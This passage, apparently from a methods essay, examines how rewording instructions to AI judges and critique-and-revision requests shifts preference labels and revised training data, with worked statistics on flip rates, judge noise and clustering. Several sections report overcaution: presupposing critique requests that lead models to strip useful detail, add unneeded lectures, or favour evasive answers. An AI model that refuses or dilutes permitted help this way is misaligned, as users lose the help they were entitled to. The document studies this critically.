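The rebuild also had problems. A fixed rotation decided which two wordings each item received, and it matched the dataset's alternation between correct and incorrect statements, so the wordings revealed the answer. A survey interviewer can safely alternate between two wordings because respondents' opinions don't alternate from one call to the next. A dataset may well have such a pattern, so the wordings have to be assigned at random. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this fault by asking what a judge with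 no understanding could score, and they recommend that others run the same check.

A program now checks that the two wordings in each pair offer the same answers, use them in the same direction, name the same quality and are not near-copies. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the wordings require the same judgement, and Bellibatlu and colleagues call that equivalence an assumption. They did not have people rate the pairs, and they disregarded a language model's approval of all of them because that check had relied on the code that produced the pairs. The benchmark's 880 items use only 40 pairs of instructions, so readers can judge the pairs for themselves. Some are doubtful. "Factually correct" and "accurate" are close in meaning, but a "stronger" response may not be a "better" one.

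The request for a one-letter answer is also firmer in some wordings than in others. One judge's replies were unreadable to the program 2.7 times as often under one wording as under the other. Unless the experiment is testing the answer format, it is best to copy the format request word for word into every version.

### Honesty and not deceiving users

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply survey research methods to the people who label training data. They propose "framing pairs", two wordings of one request, each shown to different annotators, as in a split-ballot survey. For constitutions, they suggest the principles "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which they call logically equivalent, and they propose testing whether people endorse such principles equally.

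A good way to test whether two versions ask for the same judgement is to look for a response that satisfies one and violates the other. If a user asks for a letter telling their landlord about a made-up illness, an assistant that writes it doesn't deceive the user, who knows the truth, but helping to mislead the landlord is arguably dishonest. Many people would also call presenting a guess as established fact a failure of honesty, but fewer would call it deception, which usually implies an intention to mislead.

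The two principles therefore differ in scope and probably in threshold, since only one is restricted to users. If people or judges apply them differently, it may be entirely because the principles differ in content. "AI should be honest with users" and "AI should not be dishonest with users" are closer in meaning but not identical, because a refusal to answer is neither honest nor dishonest. A safer pair would be "AI must not deceive users" and "AI is forbidden to deceive users".

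Ghafouri and colleagues let versions of an instruction differ in vocabulary or sentence structure, but treat a pair as invalid if one version adds or removes information. They reject "accurate" against "accurate and complete" for this reason. The same rule should have caught the word "users", which adds a restriction in much the same way. They also accept "harmfulness" and "how dangerous" as equivalent, although an insult can be harmful without being dangerous.

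Speed may be part of the problem. The researchers' cost estimate allows two to four hours of skilled work for 1,000 pairs, or about 7 to 14 seconds each, which leaves no time to look for counterexamples. In their analysis of harm ratings, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and they recommend independent checks.

### The two running examples

"Choose the less harmful response" and "choose the more harmless response" come much closer to requiring the same judgement. Both have the judge choose between the same two responses, and neither contains an exception or sets a threshold for how serious a harm must be.

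The two wordings may ask for different judgements when both responses are harmless or both are harmful. Suppose a user asks how to store bleach safely, and one response gives sound advice while the other refuses to discuss chemicals. If neither does any harm, neither wording determines which to choose. But "harmless" can also mean inoffensive, and a judge that read it that way might favour the refusal. If both responses are recipes for poison, "more harmless" is an odd way to compare them, because neither is harmless at all. An experimenter can mark such pairs in advance and report them separately, to show whether any difference in labels comes only from them.

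Adding "choose the more harmful response" as a third version would be a mistake, even though it concerns the same quality. A program could reverse the answers before comparing them, but the judge might still choose the less harmful response by mistake, and these errors would look like effects of wording.

The two critique requests are not equivalent, because "identify how this response is harmful" presupposes harm and "say whether this response is harmful and, if so, how" does not. Of the six points Weng and colleagues use, the default rule comes closest to capturing this difference. They designed those points for policies, and a check of critique requests needs others, such as what the request presupposes, which answers it permits, which faults it names and how many it calls for. The word "ways", for example, suggests more than one fault.

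This pair also shows that equivalence can depend on the item being judged. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that equivalence is a property of the pair of instructions and not of the item, because the item is the same under both. That is reasonable for their templates, but not for the two critique requests, which call for different judgements only when a response is harmless or borderline.

A third version, "Identify how this response is harmful, or say that it is not harmful", can separate the effect of content from the effect of phrasing. It begins like the presupposing request but permits the same answers as the request with "whether". If its critiques differ from those produced by "identify how this response is harmful", the likely cause is the permission to find no fault, which is a difference in content. If they differ from those produced by "say whether this response is harmful and,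 if so, how", phrasing is a much better explanation. With only the original two requests, an experimenter could find a large effect without knowing whether content or phrasing caused it.

### If no two wordings are fully equivalent

Any change of words probably changes the meaning a little. Even turning an active sentence into a passive one moves the emphasis from the agent to the information. A sceptic could say this makes the whole effort hopeless, and Ghafouri and colleagues concede that someone could make this argument about their own pairs. Because the meaning may have shifted, a changed label alone never proves that the judge made a mistake.

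The experiment is still useful if the versions differ slightly in meaning, because small differences in meaning should have small effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that two different prompts will almost never produce exactly the same distribution of answers, so they test whether the effect of rewording exceeds two percentage points, rather than whether it is zero, after allowing for variation in the judge's verdicts on the same prompt. Weng and colleagues chose five points as the size that matters in practice. The effect can also be compared with the difference between the strict and lenient versions. If a supposedly equivalent rewrite changes as many verdicts as deliberately relaxing the policy does, a slight shift in emphasis is unlikely to explain it.

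Which verdicts change is also informative. Replacing "authorization" with "consent" should change a verdict only where someone had one without the other. If verdicts also change for an agent that never handled private data, the difference in meaning can't explain it. Weng and colleagues generalize this check using a dataset in which people labelled every record under both a strict and a lenient standard, and they call a record clear if the two labels agree. If a large change of standard leaves the human label the same, a tiny accidental one should not alter the judge's verdict.

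How closely the versions in an experiment must match in meaning also depends on what the developer was trying to say. If the developer would have accepted either version, any difference the choice makes to the training data is unintended, even if the versions differ in meaning. If the developer looks at the changed labels and finds that the distinction matters, as it might with consent and authorisation, then the original instruction was ambiguous on a point the developer needed to decide.

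## Measuring a wording effect on critiques and preference labels

An AI judge can assess the same pair of responses under both versions of an instruction with no memory of the first request, so each pair can serve as its own control.

### Running the experiment

The experimenter changes only the instruction and keeps the prompts, candidate responses, judge and judge settings the same. The experimenter runs the judge on each pair of responses four times in separate conversations, twice with each version of the instruction, as in the JudgeSense benchmark of Bellibatlu and colleagues. The repeats show how often the judge's judgment changes on the same input.

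Sending the calls in random order is still necessary. If all the calls with one version of the instructions run on Monday and all those with the other run on Tuesday, an unannounced update to the model overnight will look like an effect of wording.

The experimenter also needs to decide in advance which direction of change matters. The letters A and B are arbitrary, so a rise in verdicts for A means little. To compare "choose the less harmful response" with "choose the more harmless response", the experimenter could first mark the more cautious response in every pair, then count changes towards caution and away from it separately.

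### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs this comparison on 1,000 pairs. The judge's two verdicts differ on 50 pairs when it gets the same prompt twice, and on 120 when the wording changes. Of those 120 flips, 85 go from the franker response to the more cautious one and 35 go the other way.

| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat baseline | pairs that differ on a repeat ÷ all pairs | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
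| Raw flip rate | pairs that differ across wordings ÷ all pairs | 120 ÷ 1,000 = 12% |
| Excess flip rate | raw flip rate − repeat baseline | 12% − 5% = 7 points |
| Net shift | (flips towards caution − flips away) ÷ all pairs | (85 − 35) ÷ 1,000 = 5 points |

The net shift needs no correction for noise, because noise alone would produce about 25 flips in each direction, and these cancel. Noise still makes the net shift less precise. Each pair contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the shift, so the variance per pair is 0.12 − 0.05², or 0.1175. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, and a 95% interval from about 2.9 to 7.1 points.

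The result would be much less precise if each wording were tested on a separate group of 1,000 pairs. If about half the verdicts in each group favour the cautious response, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 2.2 points. The interval around the same 5-point shift would run from 0.6 to 9.4 points. Matching the precision of the paired design would take about 4,250 pairs in each group. The 120 flips also couldn't be detected, because each pair would be judged under only one wording.

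Smaller effects require more items to detect. Weng and colleagues calculate that, with a repeat baseline of 5%, an experiment needs about 185 items for an 80% chance of detecting an excess flip rate of 5 points, and 477 for one of 3 points. Detecting a net shift of 2 points when 12% of verdicts flip would take roughly 2,350 items. A small experiment that finds no effect may therefore have had little chance of detecting one. In JudgeSense, 36 of the 87 usable combinations of judge and task had estimated effects too small to detect reliably with the items available, and Bellibatlu and colleagues call these results uninformative rather than null.

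### How often judges contradict themselves

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested whether a judge model gives repeatable verdicts, as many developers assume, once its version is fixed and its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. The study used one judge from Google's Gemini family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. The judges compared answers from ten models with fixed reference answers, repeating each comparison ten times with identical input.

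On 5,000 comparisons from the Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs of the same judge disagreed on average 4.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On another benchmark, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 9.7%. A baseline measured on one judge is therefore not useful for another.

The disagreements came from a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on the rest two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The other judges had similar disagreement rates on the comparisons where their verdicts varied, so the judges differed mainly in how many of these comparisons they had. Ayyagari suspects the cause is the way cloud servers batch requests and spread them over different hardware, but did not establish this.

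Most of this noise averaged out. With every judge, each candidate's overall win or loss against the reference answers stayed the same across runs. Close rankings were less stable. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the set of top three models on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Temperature can cause more variation between repeated scores than the servers do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of this variance, depending on the judge, to using a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero. A developer should measure the wording effect at the temperature the pipeline will use to produce its labels.

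Rerunning the same prompt doesn't remove a wording effect. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that reruns measure sampling noise while the phrasing stays fixed. Averaging them gives a more precise estimate of how the judge behaves under that phrasing, but it may behave differently under another.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for published rankings. Even with five runs, any one comparison remains uncertain, because a response that loses all five could still win up to about 45% of the time. But a baseline averaged over hundreds of pairs needs fewer runs per pair. Weng and colleagues found that going from three repeats to six changed their baseline by at most 0.4 points, so it is usually better to use extra calls on new pairs.

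Ayyagari did not disable caching, in which a provider returns a stored reply to a prompt it has seen before, so the true rates of disagreement may be higher. Caching is a bigger problem in a wording experiment because it can hide disagreement between identical prompts but not between different wordings, which makes the excess flip rate too high.

### Why a noisy judge can look stable

For a given pair, let p be the probability that the judge prefers the cautious response under the first wording, and q the probability under the second. Two verdicts under different wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two verdicts under the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first wording or 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of the two same-wording probabilities from the different-wording probability leaves (p − q)². Bellibatlu and colleagues give an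 equivalent formula for any number of possible answers.

An excess flip rate near zero doesn't rule out a large net shift, because the rate depends on the square of each pair's change in probability, and squaring makes small changes much smaller. Suppose a rewording lowers the share of cautious verdicts by 20 points. If a perfectly consistent judge switches from cautious to frank on 20% of the pairs and changes nothing else, the excess flip rate is 20 points. If a noisy judge's probability of choosing the cautious response falls from 70% to 50% on every pair, the excess flip rate is only 4 points.

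JudgeSense gives a real example, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, first through direct calls and then through an agent harness (software that runs a model as an agent). The harness sent the items in batches of fifty. With direct calls, the judge gave the same rating on 99.8% of repeats and 79.2% of reworded items, a gap of 20.6 points. In the harness, those figures fell to 68.4% and 56.0%, a gap of 12.4 points. The smaller gap made the judge look less sensitive to wording, even though it had become less consistent on both repeats and reworded items.

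For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret any result in which the judge's agreement with itself is below 0.90. They adopted this limit after a pilot in which a wrong setting reduced self-agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. One objection is that the limit selects results using part of the quantity they want to estimate. They concede this and report the averages with and without the limit. Their conclusions hold either way.

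A developer whose pipeline depends on a noisy judge can't discard the judge's results. It is better to estimate p and q, either by sampling many verdicts under each wording or by reading the probabilities the judge assigns to the two answers, as the 2022 Constitutional AI pipeline did. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) models such probabilities on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of terms for the pair, the judge, a change in conditions such as a new rubric, and how far each judge's reaction to that change differs from the panel's. The same model could treat a change of wording as a change in conditions.

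The repeats also have to cover both wordings. Suppose the cautious response is chosen 60% of the time under the original wording and 90% of the time under the new one. Verdicts under the two wordings then disagree 42% of the time, but two verdicts under the original wording disagree 48% of the time. An experimenter who repeated only the original would calculate an excess flip rate of −6 points, even though the rewording made the cautious verdict 30 points more likely.

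Comparing a single verdict with a majority causes a similar error. A judge that gives the same verdict 90% of the time disagrees with a single repeat 18% of the time, but with the majority of three repeats only 12% of the time. Weng and colleagues repeat only the original policy and use the majority of three verdicts as the reference for each item. If flips are counted against that majority while the baseline compares single verdicts, subtracting the baseline removes too much. Small or negative excess rates for noisy judges are therefore somewhat suspect in such a design.

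### Which number matters for training

For most training purposes, the net shift matters more than the excess flip rate. A model trained on preference pairs learns what distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. If the extra flips go equally in both directions and are unrelated to the responses' content, they act like random labelling errors, which weaken what the model learns without teaching it a new preference. In the worked example, however, the second wording adds 50 more preferences for caution than it removes.

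The excess flip rate is still worth reporting because it indicates how many individual labels depend on phrasing. It may matter more to a developer who wants to publish the labels or use them to audit single responses.

An overall net shift of zero can also hide opposite effects. A wording might flip 60 medical labels towards caution and 60 legal ones towards frankness. The flips would cancel in the total, but a model could learn both patterns. The experimenter should therefore calculate the net shift separately for types of pair chosen in advance, such as those in which one response refuses or one is much longer. In pipelines that keep probabilities as labels, the average change in probability is a better measure. Finding out whether the trained model picks up the shift requires training runs.

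### Swapping the answers

Judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. The experimenter should present every pair in both orders under both wordings and record which response won, rather than the letter it was shown under. Ba and colleagues do this by converting each probability from a swapped prompt so that it refers to the same response as in the original order.

The new wording might make the judge more inclined to choose whichever response comes first. If the cautious response always comes first, this will look like a shift towards caution. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, the effect adds flips in both directions, which cancel in the net shift. It will still affect a pipeline that shows each pair only once, so the order there should be random.

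In one of Ayyagari's pilots, swapping the answers hardly changed how often Haiku contradicted itself (2.86% before and 2.89% after). But the answers came from two models of clearly different quality, and position matters most when two responses are nearly equal. Preference data contains many such pairs, so the pilot doesn't justify skipping the swap.

### Observations that are not independent

The standard error of 1.1 points may be too low, because changes in pairs that share a user prompt can be correlated. If the thousand pairs come from 200 prompts with five pairs each, and the changes within a prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8. The standard error then rises to about 1.5 points.

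The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws whole prompts at random with replacement, keeping all of each prompt's pairs, orders and repeats, recalculates the result, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. Zhu had 180 scored answers to only 13 questions, so Zhu resampled the questions. In JudgeSense's relevance task, the 250 items came from 50 topics, but resampling topics instead of items changed none of the conclusions.

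Judges form clusters too, because models from one developer share training data and methods. The 25 judges in JudgeSense came from eight developers, and one developer supplied seven of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore clustered their standard errors by developer. Treating the judges as independent would have made these errors 1.4 to 1.6 times smaller, and the effects on all four tasks, rather than only two, would have passed the two-point threshold for practical importance.

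A study with many judges, tasks and types of pair also runs many tests. At the usual 5% level, 20 tests of effects that don't exist will produce one false finding on average. JudgeSense uses two corrections, one of which is Holm's method. It applies this to its four main comparisons to limit the chance of even one false finding. The smallest of the four p-values must be below 1.25%, the next below 1.67%, then 2.5%, then 5%, and testing stops at the first failure.

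For individual judges and tasks, Bellibatlu and colleagues use the more permissive Benjamini–Hochberg method, with a false discovery rate of 10%. If 60 results pass, about six may be false, which is acceptable for deciding what to examine next. The analyst has to choose the main comparisons before seeing the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they set out their correction plan after the first judge's results were in.

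### Wordings as a sample

Testing more pairs of responses makes the estimate for two particular instructions more precise, but it can't show what would happen with other instructions. If "choose the less harmful response" and "choose the more harmless response" produce a net shift of 5 points, that result applies only to those two instructions. A claim that positive wording makes judges more cautious requires several pairs of instructions with the same contrast, because a single pair can't show how much the shift varies between pairs. The relevant sample size is then the number of instruction pairs. If ten instruction pairs have an average shift of 5 points and a standard deviation of 4, the standard error is about 1.3 points.

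JudgeSense has the same limit. It uses a fixed set of five templates for each task, and Bellibatlu and colleagues note that their intervals apply only to those wordings. They also gave each item just one pair of templates, so they can't say whether one template is more stable than another, because any difference might come from the items.

A better design tests every wording on every item. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how to analyse such data with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. One component measures how much a wording raises or lowers all scores. Another measures how much it changes the order of the responses, and only this effect can change which of two responses is preferred.

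Kishore's example uses simulated ratings of 120 short texts under four wordings, so its numbers illustrate the method and don't describe any real model. Four wordings were too few to estimate the variance between wordings precisely. The 95% interval ran from about a third of the estimate to almost 19 times it. Zhu also found in a simulation that three phrasings give an imprecise estimate of this variance. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings that experts have checked for equivalence. They should differ in features such as the order of the criteria or the description of the judge's role, because near-copies make a judge look more stable than it is.

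Researchers also have to check results on more than one judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared several ways of prompting judges in multiple languages, which is a bigger change than rewording. Prompting strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while the combination of strategy and judge explained 5.6%. So a strategy that raised one judge's scores could have little effect on another's, or lower them.

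### Scoring critiques and revisions

A critique is free text, so the experimenter has to turn it into data before applying the formulas. The simplest way is to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the critique alleges a harm, whether that harm is really in the response, and whether the revision refuses something that the original answered. The experimenter can then calculate a repeat baseline, an excess flip rate and a net shift as for labels. For lengths or numbers of alleged faults, the average difference per response replaces the net shift. Each response needs at least two critiques under each critique request, and the revision request must stay the same throughout.

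People who code the critiques shouldn't know which request produced them. Even with the request removed, a critique can reveal it, because "say whether this response is harmful and, if so, how" invites critiques that begin with "yes" or "no". The experimenter can cut such openings and later ask the coders to guess the request behind each critique. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Revisions are easier to blind because they rarely refer to the request. They are also more important to score when, as in Constitutional AI, only the revision enters the training set.

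With thousands of texts, a model usually has to classify them. The experimenter should choose the model version, prompt and cut-off before seeing the results, and use them for both critique requests. The classifier will still make some mistakes. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. With these error rates, a true difference of 10 percentage points would be measured as about 9, which is tolerable.

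Classifier errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between the two requests, because they can then create a difference where none exists. If one request leads critics to use the word "harmful" more often and the classifier reacts to that word, the classifier will find more alleged harms under that request even if the critics make the same points. To check for this, people should code a random sample of texts from each request and compare the classifier's error rates on the two samples.

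Length can cause the same problem, since a request that names many faults will probably produce longer critiques. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into simulated model ratings. The ratings still passed the usual checks of reliability and agreement with people. The preference showed up only in a direct test of whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length.

The classifier's prompt is also an instruction to a judge, so its phrasing may affect the scores. It is safer to score the texts with several equivalent prompts on more than one model, and to check that the difference in scores between the critique requests stays about the same. In Kishore's simulation, five runs of one prompt on one model gave a reliability of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two prompts on each of two models gave 0.88 with one fewer call. But agreement between models doesn't prove that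 the scores are accurate. Ba and colleagues warn that models with similar training may agree for the same wrong reason.

### Common failures and their signs

Some failures leave a recognisable pattern in the results.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| One version reverses the meaning of "yes" and "no" | Apparent flip rates are nearly the same for every judge |
| The judge ignores the responses | Almost every verdict is the same letter or label |
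| Noise hides the effect | Self-agreement is below about 0.90 and the excess flip rate is near zero |
| The provider returns stored replies | Repeats match word for word even at a temperature above zero |
| The model changed during the experiment | Verdicts under one wording drift with the date of the call |
| The test setting differs from the pipeline | Self-agreement changes when the calls go through the pipeline's own software |
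| The classifier rewards length | Its scores rise with length more steeply than human scores do |

The way an analyst handles missing verdicts can change the result. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini's replies were unreadable because they reached the length limit before giving a verdict. Requiring replies in a fixed data format removed nearly all of these failures. If unreadable replies remain, the analyst should report the result both with and without them. For one judge, Weng and colleagues calculated an excess flip rate of 7.6% from the readable replies alone. When they counted every unreadable reply to a reworded policy as a flip, the rate rose to 26.6%.

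Refusals are a different problem because the judge gives no verdict. In JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the calls in a task about medical passages, and 22.4% of its other replies were unreadable. Counting both as formatting failures would have given a failure rate of almost 42%. Dropping the refused items can also bias the sample, because a change of wording can affect whether the judge answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore calculated the lowest and highest values that the missing verdicts allowed for the judge's agreement across wordings, which were 0.49 and 0.75.

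## How the phrasing of a critique request shapes the revision

A critique request can change the responses in the training data, because the revised text goes into the training set with any refusals, warnings or omissions the critique led to. A change in a judge's verdict changes only the label on a preference pair.

The wording of a critique request can affect the revision by changing what the critique contains. It can also affect the revision directly. Bai and colleagues' 2022 pipeline added each instruction to the same conversation, so the critique request was still part of the model's input when it wrote the revision. A request that lists racism might make the revision more guarded about race even if the critique never mentions it.

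### Requests that assume a fault

The 16 critique requests from 2022 differ in how much room they leave for a harmless response.

| What the critic has to do | Requests | Typical phrase |
|---|---|---|
| List "ways" in which the response is or may be harmful or objectionable | 5 | "Identify all ways in which" |
| Consider whether the response is good or bad, then improve it or argue against it regardless | 3 | "how the assistant should've responded instead" |
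| Give the best case that the response was harmful | 1 | "What's the strongest argument you could give" |
| Identify "anything" harmful or criminal | 2 | "identify anything it said" |
| Say whether the response has a fault | 5 | "Discuss whether" |

The first nine requests tell the critic to find a fault or suggest an improvement even if it considers the response harmless. Three of them begin by asking whether there is a problem, so the opening words are a poor guide to whether a request lets the critic find nothing wrong. One of the three tells the critic to note if the response was misogynistic, and then to give the strongest argument that something in it could be read that way.

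Some critique requests assume that the response has a flaw, just as the survey phrase "the rising crime rate" assumes that crime is rising. A compliant critic then finds something to object to, and the revision removes it. What is removed may be a useful detail or most of the answer.

The closest experiment on this used questions with known answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) compared three ways of getting Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to reconsider its answers: repeating the question, encouraging it to find errors, and stressing confidence in correct answers. Compared with repeating the question, the error-finding prompt increased both the share of wrong answers the model corrected and the share of right answers it abandoned. The confidence prompt reduced both. These prompts differ in meaning as well as phrasing, but a critique request that presupposes harm would probably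 involve the same trade-off.

Which request works better depends on how many of the responses are harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that revisions following "identify how this response is harmful" repair 90% of harmful responses and spoil 30% of harmless ones, while those following "say whether this response is harmful and, if so, how" repair 80% and spoil 10%. Suppose also that a spoiled response counts as much as a repaired one. If 90 of 100 responses are harmful, the first request repairs 81 and spoils 3, and the second repairs 72 and spoils 1, so the first is better. If only 20 are harmful, the first repairs 18 and spoils 24, and the second repairs 16 and spoils 8, so the second is better. The two requests break even when two-thirds of the responses are harmful.

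Bai and colleagues applied their critique requests only to red-team prompts, where the original answer was usually harmful, so assuming a fault did little harm. A developer who reuses these requests in a pipeline for ordinary user questions could get much worse results.

### Naming particular harms

A request that names harms resembles the survey card that lists possible answers. The critic will probably check for the listed faults more thoroughly than for others, and the revision will then address those. The first request in the 2022 set names seven faults (harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous and illegal). None of the set's 16 requests mentions deception, privacy or bad medical advice, although "harmful" could cover all three. The requests that LangChain added later cover honesty and privacy, and one concerns needlessly evasive answers.

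A critique request and its paired revision request don't always list the same faults. One critique request includes "sexist", but its revision request does not. A critic could correctly report sexism, and the model would then be told to remove six other kinds of content. The omission looks accidental, and the word "harmful" in the revision request may well cover sexism.

Two of the 2022 requests also tell the critic to look for harm in what the user wrote. The matching revision requests then have the model politely point out or address the user's harmful assumptions. If the user's question was innocent, this could add a small lecture to an answer that had nothing wrong with it.

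An example published by Bai and colleagues shows how the topic of a critique request can determine what ends up in the answer. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the assistant gives practical advice. The first revision instead says that stealing is unethical and illegal, and suggests food banks. The third critique says the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already did. The fourth says that mentioning illegality "may be too intense for young children", and the last revision drops the point about the law. Bai and colleagues don't show which request produced which critique, but one of their 16 requests is about suitability for young children. They trained on the revisions from every round, so the data would include the last answer as well as the ones that mention the law.

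### Strong and weak words

Four of the 16 requests use the phrase "strongest argument". A critic that overstates a response's flaws after such a request is following the instruction, and its critique may be far from its own assessment of the response. The revision step cannot distinguish a deliberately one-sided argument from a considered judgment, so it rewrites the answer to meet the objections.

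Weaker wording can also make a critique request cover more responses. "May be harmful" applies to more responses than "is harmful", and almost any response "may be interpreted as offensive" by someone. In surveys, people with moderate views avoid saying "forbid" because it sounds extreme. A critic might similarly report fewer faults when the request uses "toxic" than when it uses "insensitive", though the two words also differ in meaning.

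*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) tested how the strength of a revision instruction affects accuracy on BoolQ, a set of factual yes-or-no questions. It gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same initial answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a different answer produced more changes in both directions, but the extra changes from right to wrong outnumbered those from wrong to right. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, reconsidering often reduced the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

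Because the initial answers were identical, the instruction must have caused the differences. But the instructions also varied in how strongly they urged a change, which is partly a difference in meaning. The answers were also factual, so each was either right or wrong, while a revision for harmlessness can make an answer worse in subtler ways, for example by making it vague.

### Permission to find nothing wrong

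A critique request can state that the critic may report no fault, much as a survey can offer a "no opinion" option. But in a two-step pipeline, this permission has little value unless the revision request also allows the model to leave the answer unchanged.

All 16 of the 2022 revision requests call for a rewrite, and only one adds "if possible". In the grocery example, the second critique describes the answer as "perfect", but the model still rewrites it. The changes are trivial, but they might not be in a longer answer.

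LangChain's additional revision requests also all begin with "Please rewrite", even those that follow an open question. Six of the open questions have only one realistic answer, because they set a standard of completeness that hardly any response could meet, such as considering "all relevant viewpoints". Two others contradict themselves, so a critic can't tell whether "yes" is praise or blame. One asks whether the response plagiarises but then defines plagiarism as crediting the source of any borrowed material, and the request about evasiveness has the same fault.

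Critics of mathematical and logical solutions more often have two verdicts to choose from. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the critic must end with a fixed phrase declaring the solution correct or incorrect. The prompt still encourages fault-finding, since it calls the critic "meticulous and critical" and tells it to look for contradictions.

The opposite danger is a critic that approves everything. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a critic told simply to analyse a solution approves a wrong one. When the critic studies a reference solution first, it finds the mistake. This is a single case, chosen to show the benefits of the second method, but critics of harmfulness seldom have a reference answer to study.

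### Revisions with and without a critique

Bai and colleagues had models revise answers with and without a critique, and scored the revisions with a preference model trained on human judgements of harmlessness. The critique improved harmlessness in smaller models but made little difference in larger ones. In samples from the largest, a 52-billion-parameter model, some critiques were reasonable and many were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally more harmless than the original answers. The researchers kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

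If revisions are about equally harmless after an exaggerated critique, a fair one or none at all, rewording the critique request probably has little effect on harmlessness either. This is likely at least for models like theirs and prompts designed to elicit harm, where the revision request alone specifies what to remove. In support of this, they also found that varying the number of principles, each a pair of critique and revision requests, made no significant difference to the harmlessness score. They expected a larger set of principles to produce more varied revisions but did not measure this.

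However, a harmlessness score could easily miss other effects. The human judgements behind it came from a period when, Bai and colleagues suspect, their instructions had led crowdworkers to favour evasive answers, so a needlessly evasive revision might count as an improvement. Over successive revisions, harmlessness scores rose while a separate helpfulness score fell. Nobody has reported how much of that fall came from the wording of the critique requests.

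Bai and colleagues reworded some of their principles for comparing responses after seeing bad behaviour. Models that they had trained for too long with reinforcement learning became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Three of the 16 comparison principles include warnings against responses that are preachy, accusatory, condescending or similar, but none of the critique requests does. The rewording seemed to help, but the researchers give no measurements, and the result isn't evidence about critique requests.

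### Deciding first whether to revise

In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model answers with the whole constitution in its prompt, then rates its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. It writes a critique and a revision only if at least one rating is below 3. This saves computation and should protect good answers from needless changes.

After a low rating, the critique prompt assumes a fault. It asks why the principles in question "receive poor alignment scores", and it also warns against over-correcting. The assumption is safe if the ratings are right, but Bell and colleagues found that the model's self-evaluation tends to flag violations that their separate judge doesn't find. A long constitution makes unnecessary revisions more likely, since a single low rating triggers a revision. If a model wrongly flagged each principle 5% of the time, independently of the others,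 it would revise 14% of faultless answers under three principles and 46% under twelve.

Even a correct rating can lead to an odd revision. In one example, a parent wants to motivate a child to do chores. The researchers' deliberately unusual constitution calls for major events in American history. The model's first answer has sensible advice and a checklist, but it gets a 1 for history, so the model revises it to recommend using the Great Depression or the Underground Railroad to explain household teamwork.

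The researchers compared their method with an adaptation of Self-Refine, an earlier procedure for critique and revision. The adapted prompt tells the critic to start with the heading "Problems identified" and end with a yes-or-no answer on whether the response needs revision. The critic can therefore answer that no revision is needed only after it has begun a list of problems. Both methods used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. The table shows the share of ratings that counted as violations of a principle.

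| Method | Twelve unusual principles | Helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.7% | 0.27% |
| Reflect | 3.5% | 0.20% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, one round | 1.8% | 0.60% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, all rounds | 1.4% | 0.53% |

With the unusual principles, more revision gave better results. With the familiar ones, which the model already followed, the adapted Self-Refine did slightly worse than no revision. Needless rewriting could explain this, but the results would amount to only 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations across 500 responses rated on three principles. The two methods also differ in their examples and rating scales, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the decision step.

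Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, replaced the ratings with a single decision. The model briefly considers which principles leave meaningful room for improvement, then writes REVISE or KEEP, and it may write KEEP even when small problems remain. They also instruct the model to judge the reply rather than the harmfulness of the user's topic, which guards against one source of false alarms.

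The researchers then trained models to draft, evaluate and revise in one go. They report how often four open models revised their drafts with the prompt alone and after training.

| Model | Prompt alone | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 21.0% | 100.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 46.5% | 96.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 62.8% | 91.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 98.6% |

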